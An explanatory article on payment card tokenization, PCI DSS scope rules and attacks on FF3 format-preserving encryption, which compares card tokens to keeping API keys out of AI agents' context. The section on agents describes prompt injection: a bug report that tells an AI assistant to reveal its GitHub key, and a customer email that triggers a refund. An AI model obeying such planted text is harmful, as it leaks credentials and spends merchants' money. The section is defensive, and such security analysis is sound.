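# Payment card tokenization and alias-swapping proxies as forerunners of secret substitution for AI agents

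## Card numbers, API keys and the idea of a stand-in value

Tokenization protects a sensitive value by giving software a stand-in for it, called a token. The software stores and passes around the token, while a separate, guarded system holds the real value and supplies it when needed. The payment card industry adopted the technique in the early 2000s so that a shop could charge a customer's card again without keeping the card number. Developers of AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software, now do something similar with passwords and API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to prove that it may use the service.

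### One card payment

Suppose a guest pays for a hotel room with a card numbered 4000 1234 5678 9010. This number is invented, and no bank could have issued it because its last digit, which serves as a check on the others, is wrong. The industry calls a card number the primary account number, or PAN. It has 15 to 19 digits and identifies both the bank that issued the card and the customer's account there, as Pandy and Crowe explain in *Industry Perspectives on the Evolution of EMV Payment Tokenization* (2018).

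The guest is the cardholder and the hotel is the merchant. The hotel's terminal sends the PAN and the amount to the acquirer, the company that handles card payments for the merchant. The acquirer passes the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which passes it to the issuer, the bank that gave the guest the card. The issuer approves or declines the payment, and its answer returns along the same route. Two firms often share the acquirer's role. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), a workshop report from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes banks that do little more than sponsor access to the networks while a separate processor moves the data.

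The hotel may still need the card number after the payment is approved, because the guest may order room service, stay another night, ask for a refund or dispute the bill a month later. Shift4 (2005), a payment company, listed the businesses that had come to rely on stored card data: restaurants adding tips and closing tabs, merchants with recurring billing, and hotels and car-rental firms that put many charges on one invoice. Crowe, Pandy and colleagues (2015) add in *Is Payment Tokenization Ready for Primetime?* that merchants also used the PAN to reconcile accounts, run loyalty programmes and respond to chargebacks, the reversals that follow a disputed payment.

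For most of these jobs, the merchant only needs a reference to the right account. A PAN is a poor reference because it is also a large part of what a thief needs to charge the account. A merchant that keeps PANs with its booking records can build up ten years of customers' card numbers.

Processors had the same habit on a larger scale. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint *In the Matter of CardSystems Solutions, Inc* (2006) concerns a company that obtained approvals for about 119,000 merchants. According to the complaint, CardSystems had since 1998 kept issuers' responses for up to 30 days, and on some days it held several million of them. In September 2004 a hacker got in through the company's website and installed programs that, from November, sent card data out every four days. The hacker took data on tens of millions of cards, and banks soon found several million dollars of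 purchases made with counterfeits. The counterfeits passed as genuine because CardSystems had stored the security code from the magnetic stripe along with the PAN. Deborah Platt Majoras, then chairman of the FTC, said the company "kept information it had no reason to keep".

### Token, vault and detokenization

The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Tokenization Guidelines* (2011) supply the usual definitions. The council maintains PCI DSS, the security standard for everyone who stores, processes or transmits card data. The guidelines define a token as a surrogate value that replaces the primary account number (PAN), and detokenization as the reverse step of exchanging a token for its PAN. The vault is the central store that holds the PANs and tokens and links them to each other.

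The hotel's first request goes out as before, with the real card number in it. Once the issuer approves it, the processor's vault generates a token, say x8Qf27LmZr4T9010, records it beside the PAN and returns it to the hotel. The hotel's booking system stores the token and discards the card number. Two days later the guest empties the minibar, and the system sends the processor a request to charge $18 to x8Qf27LmZr4T9010. The processor checks that the request comes from the hotel, looks up the token, finds 4000 1234 5678 9010 and sends that number on to the network. The hotel gets back an approval and its token.

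This is close to the product that Shift4 announced in 2005. Its tokens were 16 characters long, so they fitted into the card number field in merchants' software, and they ended in the card's real last four digits, so existing reports kept working. Much of the appeal was that a business such as a hotel could stop storing PANs without replacing its booking system.

In the council's general example of detokenization, an application presents a token with proof of its identity, and the tokenization system returns the PAN to that application. In Shift4's design, the PAN only moves forward, to the processor, and the merchant cannot get it back. The council prefers forward-only designs for merchants who want fewer of their systems to fall under PCI DSS, because any system that can retrieve a PAN needs the same protection as one that stores it.

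A single-use token typically represents one transaction. A multi-use token represents one PAN every time that PAN appears, so a merchant can recognise a returning customer without knowing the card number. The simplest way for the vault to produce a token is to pick it at random. A random token has no mathematical relation to the PAN, so a thief can't calculate card numbers from stolen tokens, however many there are. Other systems compute the token from the PAN with a secret key, which has its own risks. Either way, the real numbers still exist somewhere, and the council warns that the vault "often presents the most attractive target for attackers".

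### Where the practice came from

Accounts differ on who was first. *Tokens for Account-to-Account Payments* (2018), in the trade newsletter The Nilson Report, credits the Irish firm Orbiscom on the issuers' side in 2000 and Shift4 on the acquirers' side in 2005. TrustCommerce's *Where Did Tokenization Come From?* says the company built a system in 2001 for Classmates.com, a subscription site that wanted to renew memberships automatically but worried about holding card numbers. The site's founder backs that date. However, the page is undated marketing, and it presents PCI DSS as part of the background to the invention, although the standard did not appear until 2004. A press release of 5 October 2005 supports Shift4's claim. Shift4 chose not to patent the method, hoping others would copy it.

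According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston (2014), adoption of tokens lagged until October 2009, when Visa published guidelines that recommended them as replacements for card numbers. By then, intruders had breached Heartland, the fifth-largest acquirer in the United States. They entered its corporate network in late 2007 through a flaw in an old web form and took almost six months to reach the separate payment network, where they installed software that copied card data as it passed. Heartland held a certificate of PCI compliance at the time. By August 2009, it had spent more than $32 million on the consequences, according to Cheney.

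Crowe and colleagues name PCI DSS as the main driver of merchant tokenization. This seems a better explanation than rising breaches, to which Pandy, in *Securing Payments*, links the introduction of tokenization. The Heartland thieves took card numbers in transit, and a token that the vault assigns after approval doesn't protect a number on its way to being approved. Heartland itself considered tokenization and chose end-to-end encryption. For merchants, replacing card numbers with tokens left less to protect and less to prove to an auditor. Complying with PCI DSS was expensive, and a forecast that Cheney cites put the average cost for the largest merchants at almost $3 million in 2008.

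### Three things called tokens

The vocabulary never fully settled. *The Evolution of Payment Specifications and Tokenization* (Vanderhoof and Allen, 2015), a set of slides, notes in a footnote that the industry was still defining its terms. Three kinds of stand-in value are easy to confuse.

The hotel's x8Qf27LmZr4T9010 is a storage token, also called a security token or an acquirer token. It is used between one merchant and its processor, or inside the merchant's own systems if the merchant runs the vault. The card network and the issuer never see it. The merchant must capture the PAN before the token can protect it.

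A network token replaces the PAN before the purchase begins. EMVCo, a consortium owned by six card networks, published the specification in March 2014. When a customer adds a card to a phone wallet, a token service provider, which in the early years was the card network, issues a token for the phone to hold. At checkout the phone presents the token, and the merchant and the acquirer handle it as if it were a card number. The network then swaps it for the PAN and asks the issuer for approval. A network token has to look like a PAN to pass through these systems. Vanderhoof and Allen describe a number of 13 to 19 digits that passes the basic checks on an account number but never matches a real one. Because the token can start a payment, the token service provider can restrict it to a particular device, merchant or channel, and a one-time code called a cryptogram may accompany each use.

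An alias is a stand-in value issued by a data-vault company, which stores card numbers and other sensitive data for other businesses and need not be a payment processor. The business keeps the aliases in its own database. When it has to send the real data to someone, it routes the request through the vault company's proxy, which replaces each alias with the real value and forwards the result. The recipient gets an ordinary request containing the PAN and may never learn that an alias was used. A storage token usually ties a merchant to the processor that issued it, whereas a business with aliases can send the same card to different processors.

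Vanderhoof and Allen list a different third item, the issuer token, their term for the virtual card numbers that some banks generate for customers.

### Keys in an agent's context

An AI agent consists of a language model and a set of tools. The model itself only reads and writes text. Software around the model gives it a task and a list of tools, carries out its written requests, such as "open this page" or "run this command", and adds the results to the text. The model then reads everything again and writes its next step. The context window is the text that the model can take in at one time. It holds the user's instructions, the conversation so far, documents that the agent has opened and the output of its tools, and the model can repeat any of it.

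Many of the tools need credentials. An agent that files bug reports on GitHub needs a GitHub key, and the quickest way to provide one is to paste it into the chat. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent's software then copies the key into the conversation history, from which it can reach logs, long-term memory, code that the model writes and error messages. Most of these systems are designed to retain data, so it is hard to find every copy afterwards. If the key is long-lived, whoever finds a copy can use it from any computer. Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes a credential vault for agents, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the way the key spreads does not depend on their product.

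Their title plays on conflicting meanings of "token". For people who build language models, a token is a fragment of text that the model processes, while for people who run online services, an access token is a credential, so it is the secret itself rather than a stand-in. "Placeholder" is the safer word for what an agent holds in place of a real key.

A model can reveal a key in its context window because someone asks for it, and that person need not be the user. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that the model will read, to make it follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a bug report might end with a line telling any AI assistant to include its GitHub key in the reply "for verification". The model receives the user's request and the bug report as one run of text, so it may treat the planted line as part of its job. According to Kenney and colleagues, no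 published defence fully prevents this.

A key can also leak without an attacker. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, the downloadable bundles of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. They drew 17,022 at random from a marketplace of 170,226, searched them for credential handling, and ran the suspicious ones in an isolated environment with dummy credentials. They confirmed leaks in 520 (3.1%), but may have missed some because the search began with a list of keywords. The most common fault was debug printing, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 vulnerabilities they counted. Programmers often have a program print its internal values while they look for a bug. On an ordinary machine, a printed key goes no further than a screen or a log file. Agent software feeds printed output into the context window,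 and a later question can lead the agent to reveal the key.

The hotel's booking system and the agent must therefore both use a value that they should not have access to. The issuer needs the PAN to find the guest's account, and GitHub needs the key to check who is calling. The software that starts the request needs neither, as long as the request contains the right value when it arrives. So the remedy that Kenney and colleagues describe resembles Shift4's. The model names a connection, such as "GitHub", and a trusted component outside the model adds the key to the outgoing request.

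A planted instruction cannot extract a key that the model never had, but it can still get the agent to delete a repository if the key allows deletion. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding such a component, using their own judgement rather than measurements. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with more privileges than it needs fell only from 20 to 15.

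## The PCI Council's 2011 guidance on when tokens take a system out of scope

A merchant that replaces card numbers with tokens still has to work out which of its systems are in scope for PCI DSS. The scope includes the cardholder data environment (CDE), which is the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data, and whatever connects to it. Under the current edition, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), an entire network is in scope if nothing inside it separates the card data from the rest. A marketing server on the same network as a database of card numbers can therefore be subject to the full set of controls.

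Tokenization vendors promised to shrink this burden. Bob Russo, the council's general manager, said in iTnews' *PCI Council issues tokenization guidance* that at least a dozen types of product were on sale and that merchants had little but vendors' messaging to help them choose. A task force of retailers, processors, assessors and vendors, including Tesco, Nike and Shift4, drafted guidance. The council published it on 12 August 2011 as an information supplement, a type of document that explains the standard without changing it. In the accompanying press release, the PCI Security Standards Council (2011) presented tokenization as a way to reduce the effort of an assessment, and Russo warned merchants not to treat it as an alternative to PCI DSS.

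### Which systems stay in and which may leave

The PCI Security Standards Council puts the entire tokenization system in scope, including the software that generates tokens, the vault, the mapping between tokens and PANs, and the cryptographic keys. Any other system that can exchange a PAN for a token, or a token for a PAN, is also in scope. So is any system with access to those processes, and anything else inside the CDE or connected to it.

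A system that handles only tokens may fall outside. Section 3.1.2 of the supplement gives the conditions, which amount to these:

- Nobody can feasibly compute the PAN from the token, from a collection of tokens, or from other pairs of tokens and PANs.
- An attacker who takes over the system and its tokens still cannot retrieve the PAN.
- Segmentation, meaning barriers within the network, separates the system from every program and person able to detokenize its tokens, reach the vault or keys, or see the data that went into the tokens.
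- The system has no connection to the tokenization system.
- It sits outside the CDE, has no connection to it, and holds no credentials that would open any part of it.
- It receives no card data through any other channel.
- If it handled card data before tokenization, someone has examined it and confirmed the secure deletion of every trace.

All the conditions except the one about computing the PAN concern the system and its surroundings rather than the token itself, so the same token can be out of scope on one server and in scope on another.

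### Six systems in one shop

An online shop might have a checkout, an order database, an analytics system, a support desk and a refund service. The checkout collects the customer's PAN, sends it for approval and writes it to the order database. Analytics loads a copy of the orders every night and uses the PAN to recognise returning customers. Support staff look up orders by PAN. When they grant a refund, the refund service fetches the PAN from the order database and sends it to the payment processor. All five systems handle PANs, so all five are in scope.

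The shop then subscribes to a token service that its processor runs. The checkout still collects the PAN, but it exchanges the number for a token and writes only the token to the order database. The refund service now sends the processor a token and an amount, and the processor replies with whether the refund succeeded.

A year later, the shop wants to send some refunds through a second processor, which cannot read the first one's tokens. So the shop gives the refund service permission to retrieve PANs.

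| System | Before tokenization | After tokenization | Once the refund service can retrieve PANs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | In | In | In |
| Token service | Does not exist yet | In | In |
| Order database | In | Unclear | In |
| Analytics | In | Can be out | Can be out |
| Support desk | In | Can be out | In |
| Refund service | In | Unclear | In |

The checkout never leaves scope because it is the capture point, where the PAN enters the shop's systems. Analytics has the most to gain because it needs multi-use tokens to recognise returning customers but does not need the PAN. It can leave scope once the shop has purged old PANs from the analytics tables and backups and separated analytics from the checkout and the token service. The support desk can leave scope under the same conditions, although a customer who emails a photograph of a card brings card data back in.

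Whether the two unclear entries are in scope depends on what "connected" means. The checkout belongs to the CDE and writes to the order database, so a strict assessor could call that database connected. The refund service sends its requests to the company that runs the vault, and the council does not make clear whether ordering a refund with a token counts as access to the tokenization system. It recommends forward-only designs for refunds too, but never says whether a refund service of this kind is in scope.

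If the refund service is allowed to retrieve PANs, it clearly becomes part of the CDE. The order database and the support desk also return to scope, even though their code hasn't changed, because they exchange data directly, with no barrier between them, with a service that can detokenize the tokens they hold. The shop could reduce the number of systems affected by building a small separate service that retrieves the PAN, sends the refund itself and returns only the result. The PAN would then never reach the refund service, but it would again be unclear what counts as a connection.

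### The complaint that nothing clearly leaves

The supplement puzzled Adrian Lane, an analyst at the research firm Securosis, and the other readers he telephoned. In *Tokenization Guidance*, Lane (2011) objected that section 3.1.2 lists objectives where a merchant would expect a definition, and that the list doesn't account for where the vault is or what type of token the merchant uses. The council also wanted merchants to evaluate every system that holds tokens, and Lane asked how anything could then be out of scope. He concluded that the guidance would never reduce scope.

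Lane's claim goes too far, because the shop can check its analytics system against each condition and determine whether it is in scope. Lane confuses the work of deciding scope with the work of complying. The shop does have to review the system, but if it is out of scope, the shop saves the work of applying the standard's controls to it. Lane also relies on the council's statement that a merchant's environment is in scope if the merchant can retrieve PANs, but that statement doesn't cover merchants who cannot.

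Lane has a point about the wording. The council says a system would "also need to meet" its conditions, and describes an isolated, token-only system as "possibly out of scope". A merchant could meet every condition and still not be sure that its system was out of scope. The council doesn't define "connected" or say how much computing effort makes an attack infeasible, and it provides no test procedure. Lane predicted that assessors would keep everything in scope because they would take the blame for a breach.

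Under Lane's much shorter rule, a system is out of scope if it has replaced all its PANs with random tokens and cannot retrieve card data. This would immediately settle whether the order database is in scope, but it ignores network connections. The Heartland intruders reached the payment network through the corporate one, and an attacker can use a server that holds only tokens in the same way. The council was therefore right to ask about connections, even if it did so vaguely. Lane's firm, Securosis, also had some commercial interest in a rule that favoured random tokens. Protegrity, a vendor with a seat on the task force, distributed the firm's *Tokenization Guidance*, a longer paper that included his critique.

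### The 2015 guidelines and the problem of lookalikes

The supplement allowed three ways of making tokens: encrypting the PAN, hashing it with a one-way function, or assigning an unrelated value such as a random number. It warned that a token made by encryption is an encrypted PAN and might bring further obligations, which the council was still considering. Lane told iTnews he would also have liked a clear statement that neither hashes nor format-preserving encryption, whose output has the same length and alphabet as its input, was a suitable alternative to tokenization.

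The PCI Security Standards Council's *Tokenization Product Security Guidelines* (2015) classify tokens more carefully than the 2011 guidance, as either irreversible or reversible. They are meant mainly for companies that build, buy or test tokenization products. Nobody can turn an irreversible token back into a PAN, although some irreversible tokens let a merchant confirm that a particular card produced them. Reversible tokens can be cryptographic, which a product computes with a key, or non-cryptographic, which it can only look up in a vault. A product counts as reversible if detokenization is technically possible, even if its maker never intends to allow it.

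The council also gave evaluators criteria for tokenization products. Pairs of tokens and PANs should be statistically independent, so that an attacker who has collected many pairs learns nothing about the next one. A product should log every request to create or redeem a token without recording full PANs, and it should monitor requests for unusual patterns and alert staff.

None of this answered Lane's main question, because the guidelines expressly do not address scope. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, went further in its note on their release, advising that non-cryptographic tokens fall outside scope while encrypted ones stay in. That may be a sensible forecast of what assessors will accept, but it is not in the guidelines. The council explains in *Which types of tokens are addressed by the PCI SSC tokenization documents?* that it has no validation programme for the guidelines either,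 so a merchant must rely on the vendor's own evaluation or pay for one.

They do offer a better way to tell a token from a card number, a practical difficulty that the supplement had raised. The PCI Security Standards Council gave three sample tokens in 2011. One turns the PAN 3124 005917 23387 into 7aF1Zx118523mw4cwl5x2, whose letters distinguish it from a card number. Another consists only of digits but has 21 of them, two more than the longest PAN. A third keeps the card's first six and last four digits and fills the middle with letters and numbers.

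The hard case is a token with the length and alphabet of a real PAN. If the token service breaks and the checkout starts writing real PANs to the order database, nobody looking at the table will see a difference. The merchant may leave those numbers unprotected, and an assessor may pass the database as token-only. The council therefore asked for a mechanism to distinguish tokens from PANs, and for vendors to share it with their customers. Lane replied that merchants and assessors could not tell the two apart with any certainty and that there was no good solution. He advised against tokens that preserve part of the card number.

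By 2015, the council had named two ways to distinguish tokens from card numbers. A product can give its tokens an unmistakable format or a reserved range of leading digits. Or it can attach a label that software either treats as a single object with the token or can check for changes. The reserved range makes checking easy, so Lane was too pessimistic. However, a token cannot both begin with reserved digits and keep the card's real first six, which identify the issuing bank. A merchant who wants to keep those six digits in an otherwise card-like token has to depend on the label, which can be lost when someone exports a table to a spreadsheet.

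### Security codes and tokens that can pay

The supplement rules out tokenizing the printed security code, the PIN or the full contents of the magnetic stripe. The standard calls these sensitive authentication data, and a merchant must make them unrecoverable once the issuer has approved or declined the payment. The merchant may not keep them even in encrypted form. A reversible token would break this rule because a vault would have to store the real value. The counterfeiters in the CardSystems case relied on stored data of this kind. Issuers may keep the data because they create these codes and need them to check payments.

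Section 4.1 of the supplement covers a different risk, high-value tokens, which can themselves be used to start a transaction. A thief who steals one may not need the PAN, so the token can be worth as much as the card number. The council asks for extra controls to detect and prevent fraud with these tokens. It adds that they might be in scope even if nobody can turn them back into PANs, and refers merchants to their acquirer or the card brands for a ruling.

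The conditions in section 3.1.2 do not cover the risk described in this warning. They all protect the secrecy of card data, so a high-value token can meet every one of them and still let a thief spend the cardholder's money.

It is harder to say how many tokens are high-value, because a token's value to a thief depends on what else the thief controls. In the earlier hotel example, the processor accepts the token only from the hotel, so a thief who has only a copy of the booking database cannot use it, but one who also has the hotel's login to the processor can.

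The council's later statements do not clear this up. The council's *What is the difference between 'acquiring tokens', 'issuer tokens', and 'Payment Tokens'?* describes "acquiring tokens", the hotel's kind, as unusable for new authorizations but usable for stored-card and recurring payments. The 2015 guidelines, however, allow acquiring tokens to take part in authorization. The council may mean that such a token cannot begin a purchase at a shop where the customer has never presented the card, in which case the token is still dangerous at the one merchant where it works.

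The PCI Security Standards Council's *How does PCI DSS apply to EMVCo Payment Tokens?* requires a cryptogram or other sufficient limits on the use of network tokens. It also repeats the rule that a system holding only network tokens remains in scope if it connects to systems that hold card data.

### What holds under PCI DSS v4.0.1

According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*, version 4.0.1 of the standard appeared in June 2024 and became the only active version when the council retired v4.0 at the end of that year. The council still lists the 2011 supplement as general guidance. The standard's chapter on scope has no passage about tokens, so a system that handles only tokens has to pass the same test as any isolated system. It is out of scope if it could not affect the security of card data "even if that component was compromised".

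This test is easier to apply than the list from 2011. The shop asks what an intruder in full control of a system could reach. In analytics, the intruder could reach only tokens and sales figures, so that system passes. The order database passes if it only accepts finished orders from the checkout. It fails if the checkout also loads part of its payment page from the database, because an intruder could alter the page and capture PANs. The refund service passes if the processor returns only results, although an intruder there could still issue refunds.

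A strict assessor can still point to the yearly confirmation of scope, for which the PCI Security Standards Council tells merchants to include all systems "connected to" the CDE. But the council's definition of the CDE includes systems with "unrestricted connectivity" to those that handle card data, which suggests that a narrow, controlled link is acceptable. According to its *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes*, the council also replaced references to the security of the CDE with references to the security of the card data itself, where appropriate. This change favours the more lenient reading.

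The council has since adopted most of what Lane wanted on encryption. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How does encrypted cardholder data impact PCI DSS scope?* (2026) confirms that encryption alone does not take card data out of scope. But the council's *How does encrypted cardholder data impact PCI DSS scope for third-party service* (2026) says an outside provider may be able to treat the data as out of scope if someone else encrypted it and the provider has no access to the keys or the readable numbers.

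If the shop makes its tokens by encrypting PANs with its own key, they stay in scope for the shop, because the standard covers encrypted card data when the organisation that can access it can also access the key. Moving the order database to a separate network would not change this, since the shop would still control both the database and the key. With random tokens, the shop could run its own vault and still isolate its analytics system from it. Attackers have also found weaknesses in the methods that compute tokens from card numbers, but the scope rule would apply even if the encryption were perfect.

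Lane had also called it unjustified to hold merchants responsible for a token service that they buy but cannot inspect. The council has not changed its position on this, so a merchant that hires a compliant provider is still responsible for its own compliance and must check the provider's status at least once a year.

Systems can also come back into scope unintentionally. *PCI compliance tokenization*, a guide from Stripe, which sells payment services, describes a business that connects a new analytics tool, and a support team that exports transactions to a spreadsheet and finds a real PAN among them. PCI DSS version 4.0.1 has a new passage on card data received through an unintended channel, such as a photograph emailed by a customer. The merchant may either secure the channel as part of the CDE or delete the data and block the channel from being used for card data.

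### AI systems in payment environments

The PCI Security Standards Council published its first guidance on AI on 17 March 2025, according to Wolf & Company's *What the PCI Security Standards Council's AI Guidance Means for Assessors* (2025). It covers assessors' own use of AI, for example to review a merchant's documents. That September, the council published *AI Principles*, by Jamieson (2025), which covers AI inside payment systems. The principles are advice, apart from a reminder that AI systems must meet whatever PCI requirements already apply. A merchant cannot claim an exemption because a model is complex or hard to understand.

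The PCI Security Standards Council recommends that merchants keep high-impact secrets and unprotected card data away from AI systems, which can leak sensitive information. These secrets include cryptographic keys, API access tokens and user credentials, but not credentials specific to the AI system. An AI system that needs access should have its own traceable, revocable credentials with narrow permissions. Where possible, these credentials should be bound to the system so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere.

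For AI systems that handle payments, the council suggests payment tokens or single-use PANs. It also suggests limiting total spending, which merchants can accept the token or PAN, and how long it lasts, although it acknowledges that these limits go beyond PCI requirements. A shortened number may be enough for an AI system that only needs to recognise a card.

Suppose the shop adds an AI assistant to its support desk. While the assistant sees only orders and tokens, it can stay out of scope under the same conditions as the desk. Once the refund service can retrieve PANs, an assistant that sends requests to it comes into scope, even if no card number ever appears in the assistant's text. In either case, a prompt injection in a customer's email could get the assistant to order a refund. The council advises filtering what goes into and comes out of an AI system, and planning for the possibility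 that it will act as a malicious insider.

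## FF3 and the risk of computing tokens from card numbers

Random tokens need a vault, but a vaultless system computes each token from the PAN with a secret and reverses the computation to recover the PAN. A common method is format-preserving encryption (FPE), which can turn 16 digits into 16 other digits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved two FPE methods, FF1 and FF3, in 2016. Researchers found a serious flaw in FF3 in 2017 and broke the repaired version in 2021.

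### A vault or a key

A vault stores one record per card, so it grows with every new customer. Before it issues a token, it has to check that no other card already has that token and, with multi-use tokens, that the card doesn't already have one. These checks are easy in a single database but harder across two. If a customer books with the same card through European and American data centres at almost the same moment, each may issue a token before it receives the other's record. The operator can make the sites wait for each other, which slows down every new token, or let them issue duplicates and resolve them afterwards.

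An FPE system stores a key of 16 to 32 bytes, however many cards it handles. A second site needs only a copy of the key to compute the same token for each card. A server can encrypt six digits with FF1 in microseconds, because this takes about 20 runs of AES, the standard cipher that most processors support directly. A vault is slower because it has to read or write a record, usually on another machine.

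Some vaultless systems use secret tables instead of a cipher. The vendor fills large tables with random substitutions once and gives every server a copy. To make a token, the server looks up groups of digits in the tables and repeats this until each digit of the token depends on every input digit. The tables stay the same size however many cards the system tokenizes. They also serve as the key, so anyone who copies them can turn every token back into its PAN.

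A thief who steals only the hotel's booking database at first learns about the same from FPE tokens as from random ones, namely the digits the hotel chose to keep and which bookings share a card. But the thief may be able to decrypt the FPE tokens later if the key leaks or someone finds a flaw in the cipher, whereas random tokens contain nothing to decrypt.

A thief who steals the key can turn every token made with it back into a card number, including tokens copied years earlier. The thief can do this on a private computer, beyond the reach of the tokenization system's logs and rate limits. Stealing an unprotected vault is just as damaging, but copying 100 million records takes longer than copying a 32-byte key and is easier to notice. Recovering from a stolen key is also harder, because the operator has to choose a new key, which changes every token, and then convert every database that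 holds the old tokens. With a vault, the operator can cancel a single token by deleting its record.

### Six digits through a Feistel network

Ordinary encryption works on bits, so its output may not fit a field made for digits. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin and Mouha, 2025), NIST's latest draft on format-preserving encryption, gives the example of a nine-digit US Social Security number. If software converts the number to bits, encrypts them and converts the result back, it may get a number above one billion, which has too many digits. FF1 and FF3 avoid this by using a Feistel network, which splits the digits into two halves and changes one half at a time over several rounds.

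Take the hotel guest's card, 4000 1234 5678 9010. The hotel wants to keep the first six digits and the last four, so the system encrypts only the six in the middle, 345678. The left half is 345 and the right half is 678. Each round has three steps:

1. The system puts the right half through a round function, which depends on the secret key.
2. It adds the result to the left half and keeps the last three digits of the sum.
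3. It swaps the two halves.

In this example, the round function multiplies the right half by a secret key of 7, adds 9010 and the round number, and keeps the last three digits. In round 1, 678 × 7 + 9010 + 1 is 13,757, which gives 757. Adding 757 to the left half, 345, gives 1,102, and keeping the last three digits makes the changed half 102.

| Round | Left half | Right half | Output of round function | Changed half |
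|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 345 | 678 | 757 | 102 |
| 2 | 678 | 102 | 726 | 404 |
| 3 | 102 | 404 | 841 | 943 |
| 4 | 404 | 943 | 615 | 019 |

After the last swap the halves are 943 and 019, so the token is 4000 1294 3019 9010. To recover the PAN, the system runs the rounds backwards and subtracts instead of adding. It puts 943 through the round function for round 4, gets 615 again, and subtracts that from 019 to get −596. Adding 1,000 brings this back into range as 404. The system never has to reverse the round function, so a designer can make that function as complicated as necessary.

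Multiplying by 7 is too simple for real use, because anyone with a few pairs of PANs and tokens could work out the key. FF1 and FF3 instead build their round functions from AES, with ten rounds in FF1 and eight in FF3.

The 9010 in the round function is the tweak, an extra input that doesn't have to be secret. Here the tweak is the card's last four digits. A card with the same middle digits but ending in 9011 would get 001434 in the middle of its token instead of 943019.

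Dworkin and Mouha explain why the choice of tweak matters. In a database of 100 million cards, about 100 will share any given six middle digits. If the system encrypts those digits with the same tweak for every card, all 100 tokens will contain the same six encrypted digits, and a thief who learns one of the card numbers can fill in the middle digits of the other 99. If the tweak is the card's other ten digits, the encrypted digits will almost certainly differ, and knowing one card number does not help the thief recover the others.

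### Attacks on any small Feistel cipher

A cipher's domain is the set of values it accepts. For six-digit inputs, the domain contains one million values. Cryptographers often describe a domain's size by N, the number of values that each half of the input can take, so the whole domain contains N squared values. For six digits, N is 1,000.

NIST approved FF1 and FF3 in March 2016 in the first edition of *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2016). NIST had dropped another candidate, FF2, after the National Security Agency advised that it was weaker than expected. FF1 and FF3 required a domain of at least 100 values, and NIST recommended at least a million.

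Five months later, *Message-recovery attacks on Feistel-based Format Preserving Encryption* (Bellare, Hoang and Tessaro, 2016) showed how to recover a secret message from either method when the domain is tiny. The attack uses two messages that share a right half. The first round adds the same number to both left halves, so the difference between them survives. Later rounds usually destroy this pattern, but it persists if the round function happens to give both messages the same output, which is more likely when there are fewer possible outputs. The difference therefore survives slightly more often than chance predicts, and an attacker can measure this excess over many encryptions and work back to the secret.

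The attacker needs the secret message and two others encrypted under a great many different tweaks, and must know of a message that has the same right half as the secret. For four-bit messages, which have only 16 possible values, Bellare and colleagues needed about two million examples to recover the whole message from FF3 and about 34 million for FF1. They noted that more rounds would make the attack impractical.

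Even the original standard did not allow a domain of 16 values. For larger domains, the number of examples an attacker needs grows roughly as N^6 for FF3 and N^8 for FF1, where N is the number of values that half the input can take. For six-digit inputs, that is around 10^18 examples for FF3 and 10^24 for FF1.

In *The Curse of Small Domains* (2018), Hoang, Tessaro and Trieu made the attack more realistic. Their attacker tries to recover many secret messages at once, as a database thief would, and does not need to know which known message resembles which secret. The known messages must together cover every possible right half, but a large enough random sample will do that. With enough targets, the work needed to recover each one falls by a factor of about N. They also found that FF3 was weaker for odd lengths because it splits them unevenly. Three digits, for example, become a half with 100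 values and a half with ten.

These attacks all need the same secret encrypted under many tweaks, which a card database rarely provides. If the tweak is the rest of the card number, the system encrypts each card under only one tweak. A processor might add the merchant's identity to the tweak, so each merchant gets its own token for a card. A thief who stole the tokens from every merchant the cardholder had used would then have perhaps a few hundred encryptions of the same secret. The danger is greater where software picks a fresh tweak for each transaction or lets an outsider choose it.

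### How the tweak broke FF3

In 2017, Betül Durak and Serge Vaudenay found a fault specific to FF3. *Attacks Only Get Better* (Hoang, Miller and Trieu, 2019) describes Durak and Vaudenay's attack and speeds it up.

FF3 numbers its eight rounds from 0 to 7 and XORs each round number with one half of the tweak to make the rounds different. An attacker can flip one chosen bit in each half of the tweak so that rounds 0 to 3 use the combined values that rounds 4 to 7 used before, and vice versa. If the cipher performs four rounds, f, and then four more, g, under the original tweak, it performs g and then f under the altered one.

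The attacker encrypts a value under the original tweak, then repeatedly encrypts the result to build a long chain. The attacker builds other chains the same way under the altered tweak. With enough chains, the starting value of one will match the halfway point of an encryption in another. From there the two chains stay aligned, and pairing their values gives the attacker inputs and outputs of f. Four rounds are much easier to break than eight. Once the attacker has reconstructed both f and g, they can build the full codebook, a table that gives the plaintext for every ciphertext under the original tweak.

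Ignoring constant factors, Durak and Vaudenay's attack needs N^(11/6) chosen plaintexts (values that the attacker picks to have encrypted) and N^5 steps of computation. For six digits, that is several hundred thousand encryptions and about 2^50 steps. Hoang and colleagues cut the computation to about 2^30 steps, roughly a billion, which an ordinary computer can manage. In their experiments on a domain of 262,144 values, they used 165,140 encryptions and succeeded a third of the time. Durak and Vaudenay had used slightly more encryptions and succeeded 77% of the time, but needed about 500,000 times as much computation.

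This attack is less alarming for a token service than it looks. It requires the encryption of 165,140 chosen values, more than half as many as an attacker would need to encrypt all 262,144 under one tweak and record the answers, which takes no cryptanalysis. Hoang and colleagues concede that it is unclear how anyone would make so many chosen queries in practice. But a sound cipher should not have such a shortcut, and NIST advised against using FF3 while it considered a repair. The fault did not affect FF1.

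### FF3-1 and the removal of FF3

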